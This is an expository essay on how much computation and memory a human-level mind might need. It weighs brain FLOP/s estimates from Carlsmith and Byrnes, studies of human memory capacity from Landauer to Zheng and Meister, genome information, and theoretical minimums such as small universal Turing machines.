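The tasks he had in mind are close to the work of a capable adult, and some are harder. One is to read a description of a complex software problem and write working code within an hour. Another is to take a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, review it as well as an average reviewer would. He also assumed that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. This matters a great deal for real machines.

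Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares estimating the brain's computation to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs when the only bridge across the river is made of steel. You first have to know how many bricks can replace a given amount of steel. The brain is like the steel bridge because nobody thinks it works by doing FLOPs.

Carlsmith uses four methods to estimate the brain's computation. The mechanistic method counts the brain's signals. The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate. The limit method applies a physical limit to the brain's energy use, and the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move data.

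| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Newer neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Programs that recognise objects in pictures | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's 20 watts | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
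| Communication | Data traffic compared with one graphics chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Data traffic compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Each spike that reaches a synapse makes the receiving neuron a little more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each one receives per second, and then by the FLOPs a computer would need to imitate the effect of one spike. His low and high figures are

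10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith's firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, which often assumed around 100 spikes per second. His main reason for the lower rate is the brain's limited energy supply. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons averaging 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that at 13 per second they would use more than the whole body does.

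One FLOP per spike is enough if all that matters is how far the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, since a computer can add that amount to a running total. The effect of a real spike also builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs to reproduce this. Carlsmith allows up to 100 for other complications. He thinks learning, which mostly changes the strength of synapses, probably takes no more computation than this.

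A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Simple models of a neuron need about 100 FLOP/s, and the more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model needs about a million. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s again. Carlsmith says he didn't choose the low and high ends separately for each part, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

Brain cells have other ways of signalling, but most are slower or rarer. For example, some neurons release larger molecules that drift through the surrounding tissue, and a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of them. Carlsmith's best guess is that these signals add little to the total computation, even where they matter to what the brain can do.

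The result depends heavily on counting only the moments when a spike arrives. If a program has to update every synapse every millisecond, the total rises to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Single neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models suggest. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of one neuron, and needed a network that uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. One such network for every neuron in the brain would use 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this figure little weight because a smaller network might be enough.

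The true figure could also be below 10^13. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use large groups of them to represent the same thing. One study could describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons with about ten variables. A program on a noise-free computer might need to keep track of only those ten. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

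All of this is uncertain, because neuroscientists don't know how the brain processes information. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Jonas and Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s that engineers understand completely. They found interesting patterns in the data, but the methods didn't reveal how the chip works.

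Even by the lowest mechanistic figure, a 386 could never imitate the brain cell by cell at human speed. A fast 386 executes about one instruction per second for every ten thousand neurons in the brain. A human-level program for it would have to get the same results by very different means.

### Pictures and data traffic

The functional method begins with a task that both a brain and a program can do. Carlsmith updates Moravec's retina calculation and adds one for the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories about as accurately as people do, uses 10^9 FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate.

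The next two steps are mostly guesswork. The program handles unusual pictures poorly, so in his middle estimate Carlsmith multiplies its computation by 100 to reach full human ability, which gives 10^12 FLOP/s. He then supposes that this kind of recognition takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the whole brain. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up" and isn't sure it makes sense to equate the program's work with a fraction of the brain's.

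Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with programs that recognise speech and translate text, and got lower totals of about 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts' summary of published estimates, *Brain performance in FLOPS*, he concluded that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. The speech recogniser he used needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker, or roughly a hundred fast 386s, though a better program might need less.

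Carlsmith reports two estimates based on the communication method, neither of which he had checked closely. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons. The V100, a graphics chip used for AI, moves ten times as much to and from its memory and does 10^14 FLOP/s. If evolution balanced computing and communication roughly as chip designers do, the brain probably does no more computing than a V100. AI Impacts instead compared the brain's traffic with that of eight supercomputers, and its estimate of the brain's computing was at least a hundred times higher. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the result depends so much on which machine the brain is compared with.

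### What twenty watts can erase

The limit method comes from physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, the smallest unit of information, a single 0 or 1. Setting a memory cell to 0 regardless of what it held before is an erasure, because afterwards nobody can tell from the cell what was there. The minimum energy is

E = k × T × ln 2

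where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree), T is the temperature of the surroundings in degrees above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At the brain's temperature of 310 degrees, this comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Dividing 20 by the energy per bit shows that it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. If each number has 8 bits, a computer running on the brain's energy could do at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. The multiplying circuits in today's chips also erase about 500 bits at intermediate steps of each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

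These figures limit how many ordinary FLOPs the brain could be doing, but its operations may be nothing like ordinary FLOPs. In principle, a computer can do any calculation while erasing almost no information, if it keeps enough to run each step backwards. A brain that worked this way could stay within Landauer's limit and still do something that takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s to imitate.

Carlsmith thinks this is very unlikely, because the brain shows no sign of being that energy-efficient. A single spike in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, gives off more than ten billion times Landauer's minimum energy, and one physicist told him that a spike carries about one bit. This is good evidence that 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, but it comes from how inefficient neurons are and depends little on Landauer's limit.

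The calculation can't be used to estimate the least computation a mind needs. Its only inputs are power and temperature, so it would give the same maximum for a 20-watt light bulb in a room at body temperature. Much of the brain's energy isn't used for computing. Byrnes points out that a long nerve fibre uses energy all along its length just to move a spike from one end to the other. Even if we could measure exactly how many bits the brain erases, a different program might do the same intellectual work while erasing far fewer.

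### Copying a brain in detail

Research on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a particular person's brain into a computer, gives much higher figures. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing this would take at different levels of detail. According to AI Impacts, participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought three levels were the most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s, modelling the cells' electrical behaviour in more detail would take 10^22, and including their chemistry would take 10^25. The highest estimate, 10^43, was for tracking the random behaviour of single molecules.

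Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to copy a brain without understanding it, which is a different question from Carlsmith's. Such a copy has to include every detail that might matter, whereas someone who knows what the brain is calculating can leave most of the details out. A commenter on AI Impacts' page pointed out that simulating three large molecules and a few thousand smaller ones around them in real time takes a powerful computer, but that this doesn't mean the molecules do more useful computing than a Z80, a home-computer chip that a cheap processor can imitate perfectly. The emulation figures are therefore very weak evidence that a mind needs that much computation.

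### One gaming PC

In a January 2023 post, Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85% probability that a top gaming PC of 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. He corrected parts of the post in June 2024 but stood by both figures.

The claim is about running the AI, after someone has trained it elsewhere. It keeps his high standard, science at von Neumann's level, and his three years of refinement, during which he assumes little help from the AIs themselves. (If they helped a lot, he would expect it to take less time, and if only a few people knew the method, more.)

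Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a mind needs, but he doesn't expect AI to beat the brain by a huge margin just because evolution didn't select for writing code or inventing technology. When people suggest cleverer designs for a mind, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or does something better. He also rejects the view that evolution gave the brain so much finely tuned machinery that programmers will take a very long time to match its efficiency.

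The card has only about a twelfth of the speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, so Byrnes needs a lower estimate. He starts from Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second and removes the top of the range. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15, because getting the higher figure means assuming that too many neurons have as many connections as the large cells of the cortex. He also prefers a firing rate near 0.1 spikes per second. That leaves 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, and he allows one FLOP for each.

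He then argues for reducing the estimate further, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program that does the brain's job directly would need less computation than a simulation of its neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify the number. Even without this reduction, the top of his range is 10^14 FLOP/s, about what the card can do, so he calls that figure very conservative. With the full reduction, the range would be 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, which is still ten thousand to a hundred thousand times the speed of a fast 386.

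### A calculator inside a laptop

To explain the last cut, Byrnes compares two ways a laptop can multiply two numbers. It can multiply them directly, which takes a few ticks of its clock. Or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip doing the multiplication, tracking thousands of transistors (the tiny switches that chips are made of) and the wires between them. The simulation gives the same answer but takes vastly more work, so someone who knew only that method would badly overestimate how much computing it takes to multiply.

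Carlsmith describes a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502 processor, which normally runs at about 1 MHz. On a computer with a clock a thousand times faster, the simulated chip ran at a thousandth of its normal speed, so the computer needed about a million clock cycles to simulate each cycle of the 6502. Carlsmith also applies his mechanistic method to the V100, a chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do.

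In the Super Nintendo example, which Byrnes added in December 2025, the exact imitation needed about a thousand times the console's clock speed, while the looser ones needed only about eight times. The 2011 article he took it from also describes a program that simulates every transistor in very old arcade games. Even the fastest computer in 2011 couldn't run *Pong* (1972) at full speed this way.

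Imitating a machine can take anywhere from about eight times the original's computation to a million times or more, depending on how closely the imitation follows the parts. It is unclear whether the brain's spikes are more like a calculator's transistors or the digits it works on. If they are like the transistors, a program that skips them could use far less computation. If they are more like the digits, Carlsmith's count is already at the right level, and there may be little room to reduce it. Christiano expected that the brain does at least some tasks in close to the most efficient way possible and uses most of its resources on them. If he's right, no program could do those tasks with much less computation.

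To run on a 386, a program would have to get by with a hundred-millionth of the computation, starting from 10^15 FLOP/s, or a millionth, starting from the bottom of the mechanistic range. Using a 6502 takes about a millionth of the computation needed to simulate its transistors, so counting the brain's parts can't rule out a 386. That doesn't make such a reduction likely for a mind, because the 6502 is a simple chip that engineers designed to do its sums directly.

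### Keeping the card busy

The main technical objection is that a graphics card reaches its top speed only on certain kinds of work. Jacob Cannell, a writer on brains and AI hardware whom Byrnes quotes, notes that the graphics chips of 2022 could do up to 10^15 simple operations per second but could fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory. To reach its top speed, such a chip has to do about a thousand operations with each byte it fetches. The brain doesn't have this problem, because its synapses both store information and compute with it.

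A comment under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates what simulating a brain would require of a graphics card. Graphics cards are fast at multiplying full grids of numbers, but each neuron in the brain connects to only a small fraction of the others. A grid covering all the connections would be mostly zeros, and the card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The commenter estimates that it would have to process 10^15 grid entries a hundred times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s, which is over a thousand times the card's speed. Even without the wasted multiplications, a model with 10^14 synapses would have to read about 10^14 bytes per second from memory, which would take a hundred RTX 4090s.

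Another commenter, who designs hardware for running AI, reaches a similar conclusion from different numbers. He assumes 68 billion neurons with a thousand connections each, and updates every connection a thousand times a second, which comes to 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second. By his figures, seventeen of the data-centre chips of the time could do that much arithmetic. But at one byte per connection the model would take up 68 terabytes, and he thinks storing it would require about 960 chips.

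Byrnes replies that a program doesn't need a separate number for every synapse. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the card could read a hundred times a second. After a reader pointed to people with extraordinary memories, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. The card could read that much ten times a second if it all fit, but the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so the rest would have to be kept in slower storage.

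He doesn't think this matters much, because people seem to use very little of what they know at any one time. In his example, Alice shows Bob a painting, and Bob sees nothing special in it until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him at school, when he gets the joke at once. If Bob's brain checked everything he knew against everything he saw, he wouldn't have needed the hint. This is a fairly good reason to think a mind can work without using most of its memory at any given moment.

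But storing knowledge compactly may require extra computation. The first commenter argues that a compressed model has to use all its numbers to answer any question, whereas a larger, sparser one can use only the part it needs. If so, Byrnes can't assume both a small memory and a low FLOP count. Byrnes tests this by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He supposes that a tenth of the cortex does similar work and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that tenth uses 3 × 10^12 FLOPs per thought, ten times what he estimates for GPT-3. The commenter uses a lower figure for the brain and a higher one for GPT-3, and finds them about equal. The comparison can't settle much because it depends on how long a thought takes, but it gives no sign that the brain's sparse storage saves a lot of computation.

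Cannell also thinks that training a human-level AI would take about a thousand graphics cards rather than one, because of memory. His criticism persuaded Byrnes to lower his probabilities a little before publishing them. The criticism applies less to a 386. Its processor and memory are both slow, but a 16 MHz model can fetch about eight bytes in the time it takes to run one instruction, so its memory keeps up with its processor far better than a graphics card's does.

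### Brute force and the forecasters

Byrnes's biggest doubt is whether AI researchers would find a program efficient enough for a gaming PC. The brain may use some principle that saves an enormous amount of computation but isn't strictly necessary for intelligence. Researchers might miss it, use far more hardware instead, and still not have found it three years later. He thinks it less likely that they would settle on a needlessly complicated method and fail to notice which part made it work. In either case, a gaming PC would be too slow for the programs researchers had, even if it could run a better one.

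Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a much larger machine. In January 2023 the median of 108 forecasts was that an AI matching human abilities would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That is about 3,600 RTX 4090s. In the Metaculus discussion, Byrnes found only one specific argument for such a high number. It came from Anthony Aguirre, who expected evolution to have brought neurons within a factor of a hundred or so of Landauer's limit. That is hard to reconcile with the energy a spike uses.

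Byrnes suspects that the other forecasters assumed AI methods wouldn't improve much, so that only a bigger machine could close the gap. He also notes that the Metaculus test is much easier than his own, and that a very large language model might pass it by brute force. But the minimum computation needed for an easier test can't be higher, because any program good enough to do von Neumann's work could pass it too. Byrnes and the forecasters can both be right only if the first programs to pass the easier test use far more computation than necessary, and people can't find more efficient ones within five years.

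## How much a mind has to remember

Byrnes's gaming PC is enough only if an adult's knowledge fits into tens of gigabytes, and synapse counts suggest a figure roughly a thousand times larger. In a 1986 paper, *How Much Do People Remember?*, Thomas Landauer (not the Rolf Landauer of the energy limit) instead used memory tests to estimate how much information people retain. He got a lifetime total of about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

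Earlier estimates started from anatomy. John von Neumann added up all the impulses that nerves carry in a lifetime and got 10^20 bits. Others multiplied the number of synapses by a few bits each. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, objects that nobody knows how many of those synapses contribute to memory. He compares Landauer's method to finding a telephone line's capacity by comparing what goes in with what comes out, treating memory as a line that carries information from the past to the future.

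### Two bits a second

Landauer reviewed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes or days later they took a test, often true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would improve the score. In many experiments a second group took the test without studying the material, and Landauer counted only the difference between the groups as memory. He then divided the amount remembered by the time people had spent on the material.

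Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, goes through one of the text experiments. Readers who had never seen a passage could guess 48% of the words missing from it. Readers who had already seen the whole passage got 63%. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, or doubles the chance of a right guess, so Landauer put the gain at

log2(63 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.4 bits per word

At about three words a second, that makes 1.2 bits per second.

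*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes how Landauer estimated the information needed to recognise a picture. He imagined that each picture leaves a random string of bits in memory. A new picture will sometimes match a stored string by accident, and the viewer will wrongly call it familiar. Longer strings make this rarer, so Landauer could use the error rate to work out how long the strings need to be. He got 10 to 14 bits per picture, and two later studies, one of them with young children, found figures in the same range.

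People can seem to remember so much because a rough idea of each thing is often enough. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* describes an experiment in which people saw 10,000 pictures, and 83% of the time they could later tell which of two pictures they had seen. The two pictures usually looked quite different, so people didn't need to remember much detail. At 14 bits per picture, rough memories of all 10,000 would take up less than 18 kilobytes.

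The picture experiments gave 2.3 bits per second, and the other kinds of material gave between one and three. Minsky used the round figure of two in his 1994 article, for someone who learns twelve hours a day for a hundred years:

2 bits × 43,200 seconds × 365 days × 100 years ≈ 3 × 10^9 bits

That is about 400 megabytes, a tenth of the memory a 386 can address. At the same rate, memorising the complete works of Shakespeare, which Minsky put at 130 million bits, would take four years.

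Landauer's own total is lower because he allowed for forgetting. He estimated, without much confidence, that people lose about a billionth of what they know every second. Someone who knew two billion bits would then forget two bits per second, as fast as new ones came in, so memory could never grow beyond that size. Alan Turing had also settled on a billion bits in 1950. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, a 2018 paper, quotes him as saying that estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. The paper's own estimate, based on one bit per synapse, falls in much the same range.

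### What a memory test can miss

Smith thinks Landauer underestimated how much information each word carries. Landauer had argued that because people can guess about half the missing words in a text, each word carries about one bit. But if half the words are obvious and each of the others could be any of 64 equally likely words, the hard words carry six bits each and the average is three. Better experiments, in which people bet money on what came next in a text, found about seven times as much information in English as Landauer had. Smith therefore raises the estimated lifetime total to about 10^10 bits, or just over a gigabyte, but his scaling is rough and he wants someone to redo the experiments.

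A bigger worry is that the tests only cover things people can be asked about. Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure the rate at which anyone learns to ride a bicycle. Minsky saw no reason why painting or skiing should take much more memory, but he had no measurements either. People also remember things they weren't trying to learn. *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye* (Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz, 2017) describes an experiment in which volunteers saw pictures for half a second each, with words printed over them, and were told to watch the words. In a surprise test, they recognised the pictures well above chance, even when that required remembering details.

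In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) try to set an upper limit on how much a person can take in by looking at the fastest performances they could find. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and expert typists and players of the video game *StarCraft* manage about ten. A person who learned ten bits per second, day and night for a hundred years, would learn less than four gigabytes.

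Other researchers dispute the figure of ten bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives 39 bits per second for ordinary speech in 17 languages. Someone who listened to speech nonstop for a century and remembered all of it would still store only about 15 gigabytes. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted ten bits per second for conscious tasks but thought the rate could be much higher for unconscious ones such as walking.

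Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain learns much more unconsciously. Their example is an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that takes log2(180 ÷ 40), or about two bits. I'd expect learning to recognise faces, or to ski, to take a good deal more than a summary of which way edges point, so

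 the kittens don't settle how much perception and skill add.

Working software is better evidence of how much information skills require. Byrnes notes that programs can already recognise and produce speech, identify objects in pictures and control robots at least decently, and he believes each would compress to less than a gigabyte. He asks what all the information would be if skills needed hundreds of gigabytes.

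### Ten gigabytes, from a language model

Byrnes made his own estimate from the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. At four bytes each, they take up 700 gigabytes. He guessed that they would compress to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and would still hold a hundred times more grammar, celebrity gossip and entomology than any person knows. A person's knowledge of this sort would then take up one gigabyte. About a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about ten gigabytes.

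As a check, he calculated that someone who stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would accumulate ten gigabytes. That rate, fifty times Landauer's, seemed to him too high if anything.

The weak point is the factor of a hundred, which is a guess. A commenter objected that Byrnes was assuming his conclusion, because nobody knew whether a 2022 language model held everything needed to use language at a human level. Jacob Cannell also found the factor implausible, because people are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes replied that people's advantage is mostly in figuring out how to do things they don't yet know how to do, which doesn't require storing more facts.

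### People who remember whole books

Another reader reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, an American who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word, along with some telephone directories. Byrnes put the books at about three gigabytes if Peek stored them as efficiently compressed English. At Landauer's two bits per second, twelve hours a day, memorising that much would take more than 700 years. If the story is even roughly true, Landauer measured how much ordinary people pick up, which is less than a brain can hold.

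Byrnes didn't know whether Peek could have memorised 9,000 books of gibberish, or whether he stored pictures of the pages, including the smudges. Byrnes's revised limit of 100 gigabytes is more than anything known about Peek requires, so it allows for this uncertainty.

Other famous feats of memory also involve little data. Rajan Mahadevan recited 31,811 digits of pi, which is about 13 kilobytes, and memorised tables of random digits at 0.6 to 2.2 bits per second. The Shass Pollak, a group of mostly Polish Jews, knew all 5,422 pages of the Babylonian Talmud so well that they could name the word at a given place on a page. Smith calculates that the text compresses to about 2.5 megabytes, although remembering the pages as images would take over a gigabyte.

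The most extreme case is a woman known as Elizabeth. She reportedly looked at a pattern of random dots with one eye and, hours or days later, at a matching pattern with the other eye, and saw the three-dimensional figure that appears only when the two combine. Smith puts her rate between 20 and 16,000 bits per second. The range is so wide because the hidden figures were simple enough that she may have needed only a few of the dots. Zheng and Meister doubt the report, which dates from 1970, and know of no later study that supports it.

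A capable adult doesn't need any of these savant abilities. The reader who brought up Peek added that Peek seemed to draw few connections between the things he had read. We can therefore learn from savants how much a brain can store, but little about how much a mind needs to remember.

| What the figure covers | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Landauer's lifetime total, after forgetting | about 125 megabytes |
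| Minsky's sum for 100 years | about 400 megabytes |
| Smith's correction of Landauer | about 1 gigabyte |
| Zheng and Meister's ceiling on learning | under 4 gigabytes |
| Byrnes's first limit | 10 gigabytes |
| Byrnes's revised limit | 100 gigabytes |
| Every synapse in the brain, at 5 bits each | about 50,000 gigabytes |

### A thousand synapses for every bit

Byrnes's first estimate left him wondering why a brain would use 100 trillion synapses to store 100 billion bits, or 1,000 synapses per bit. Landauer's figure implies 100,000 synapses per bit.

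Some of the brain's storage may hold copies of the same information. Each of the many small patches of the visual cortex has to learn separately to detect edges in its part of the scene, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the cortex, and Byrnes had no equally simple explanation for the rest. He suggests that because a synapse calculates as well as stores, a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

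Zheng and Meister find little evidence for the view that the brain has spare neurons to compensate for those that are noisy or die. In the primate retina, just one neuron of each type covers each point of the visual field, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a permanent blind patch.

After publishing, Byrnes decided that he had confused useful stored information with storage capacity. A neural network with a hundred billion parameters that has learned from a single word of text has an enormous capacity but stores almost no useful information. He now thinks the cortex may keep track of a vast number of small hypotheses about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one builds up. This would also explain why AI developers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Once training is over, they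 can discard the failed hypotheses.

So a few gigabytes might be enough to store what an adult knows but not enough for that adult to keep learning. Byrnes guesses that updating these hypotheses accounts for less than 1% of the brain's activity and that a compact store would be enough for the rest, but nobody has measured this.

*Graceful forgetting* (2025) points out that the brain may also store information outside the synapses, including in DNA and RNA, with room for far more than the synapses hold. Capacity alone makes it hard to rule out that people keep everything they have ever sensed. But they would still have to find a memory to use it, and a program can leave out anything that never affects what a person says or does.

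### Storing an answer or working it out

A program that has to give the distance between any two of 10,000 cities can store all 50 million distances, which take up 100 megabytes at two bytes each. Or it can store only the cities' positions, in less than 100 kilobytes, and calculate a distance when someone asks for it. The second method uses less than a thousandth of the memory but needs more computation for every answer.

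Cannell thinks a mind would face the same trade-off, and a comment under Byrnes's post gives an example. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its parameters to work out the colour of a single point. A tree-shaped index takes up much more space but finds the point in a few steps. With a million entries, it takes roughly twenty steps instead of a million. The commenter thinks the brain is more like the tree and a language model is more like the compact network.

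Byrnes's comparison of the brain with GPT-3 gave no sign that the brain saves much computation this way. But the objection matters more for an old computer, which is short of both memory and speed. The program that needs the least memory may not be the one that needs the least computation, and a machine that can run neither might still run a compromise between them. Byrnes suspects that a 286 fails because 16 megabytes holds too little knowledge for a world as complicated as ours, and the chip is too slow to make up for it by working things out as needed.

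Some knowledge, such as the Hungarian word for bread, can't be worked out from anything else you know. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate how much of this knowledge an English speaker has to learn, assuming a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. Even children born knowing all 40,000 meanings would have to learn which word goes with which meaning. There are 40,000 × 39,999 × ... × 1 ways to pair them up, and picking the right one takes about 554,000 bits. Adding the sounds of the words and a little else brings their lowest estimate to about 100 kilobytes. The estimate comes close to showing that this much memory is necessary, though only for knowing English, and related words could lower the figure somewhat.

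Their best guess is much higher, at 1.5 megabytes. Almost all of that is for word meanings, at 300 yes-or-no distinctions per word. Grammar takes about 700 bits.

### What has to be there at birth

A mind also needs something to learn with. Human DNA has about three billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds two bits. A person can therefore inherit at most about 750 megabytes through the genome.

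The real figure is probably far lower. A lily has 37 times as much DNA as a human, so most DNA can't be instructions for anything complicated. Smith considers 98% of human DNA junk, which leaves about 12 megabytes for the whole body. This can be enough to lay out a brain because genes don't specify each connection separately. The retina has many millions of neurons but only about a hundred types, and a neuron's type determines which others it connects to.

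Smith then estimates how much of this makes a human intelligent. He models a cell's chemistry as a network of substances that speed up or slow down each other's production. His simpler model has 33,000 substances, each of which responds to two others on average. Describing the links, their strengths and the starting amounts takes about 2.4 million bits. His larger model, which also counts the pieces into which cells cut the working copies of genes, takes about 32 million bits. Humans and chimpanzees share about 98% of their DNA, so he keeps 2% of each total, which gives 6 and 81 kilobytes. He thinks either figure could be wrong by a factor of four.

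The last step is the hardest to accept, because the difference between a human and a chimpanzee is like an update to a large program, which is useless without the program itself. Chimpanzees can already see, remember and learn, and anyone building a mind from nothing would have to supply those abilities too. Smith concedes that much of the groundwork may have evolved before humans split from chimpanzees, and says that a comparison with mice would allow 5 to 15 times as much. A 2% difference in DNA also doesn't have to mean a 2% difference in the network, since a small change to one gene can affect thousands of others.

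His totals before the final division, 300 kilobytes and 4 megabytes, are a safer guide to what has to be built in. They are too high in that they cover the whole body, but they also leave out the laws of chemistry, which already operate in a cell and which a computer would have to simulate. The number of links per substance is also a guess.

Even if the figure of 81 kilobytes were right, it would only describe how to grow a learner, and most of an adult's mind is learned. At Smith's corrected rate of five bits per second, a person reading nonstop would take in more information than the entire chemical description contains after six days under the simpler model, or eleven weeks under the larger one. Landauer's billion bits, accumulated by the end of a life, are between 30 and 400 times the size of that description.

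A computer running only the starting program would know about as much as a newborn. It could spend years learning, or someone could copy in what another machine had learned. Either way, it would need enough memory to hold an adult's knowledge.

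## What mathematics can prove about the minimum

Estimates of human memory describe how much people store, but a program might need less. Mathematicians have proved minimum requirements for very simple processors, for learning programs and for some kinds of arithmetic. None of these results comes close to ruling out a 386.

### A processor with 28 rules

A Turing machine, the simple computer that Turing described in 1936, has a tape divided into cells and a head that moves along it. Each cell holds one symbol from a short list, and the head is always in one of a few internal states. At every step the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table. The table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine.

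Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how small a universal machine could be. According to a survey, *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), Minsky and Shigeru Watanabe competed in the early 1960s to find the smallest. In 1962 Minsky found one with seven states and four symbols, so its table has 28 entries. *Universal Cellular Automata and Class 4* prints the whole table. Each entry is one of 56 combinations of symbol, direction and state, which takes less than six bits, so about 20 bytes can describe the processor.

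Minsky's machine works by imitating a 2-tag system, an even simpler device that rewrites a string of letters. The system reads the first letter, deletes the first two, and adds to the end whatever its rule gives for the letter it read. If the rule for *a* is to add *bc*, then *aaa* becomes *abc*. Minsky and John Cocke had shown that such systems can carry out any computation, but their method was exponentially slow. It turned the contents of a tape into a number and then wrote a string with that many letters, so a tape of 300 cells could need more letters than there are atoms in the observable universe. In 2006 Damien Woods and Turlough Neary found a much faster method, so Minsky's machine is inefficient, but far less so than the earlier method suggested.

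Some machines are provably too simple to be universal. Pavlotskaya and Kudlek each proved that two states and two symbols are not enough if one entry in the table has to be the instruction to stop, and Pavlotskaya also ruled out three states with two symbols. The case of two states and two symbols is easier to settle because there are only about two thousand such machines.

Every commercial processor is well above this limit, so whether a 386 could think depends only on its speed and storage.

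### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses using a giant look-up table. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the same exchange and types the next line. Block thought this machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, and he used it to argue that talking sensibly doesn't prove intelligence.

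A 386 would be fast enough to look up replies in the table, but the table grows too quickly. Suppose a person types ten words at a time and has ten sensible choices for each word. There are then 10^10 possible opening remarks. At 100 bytes each, the replies take up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap modern disk, and the machine needs only ten look-ups to find the right one. After the second remark there are 10^20 possible histories, and the replies fill ten billion such disks. After the eighth, only a few minutes into the conversation, there are 10^80 histories, about one for every atom in the observable universe.

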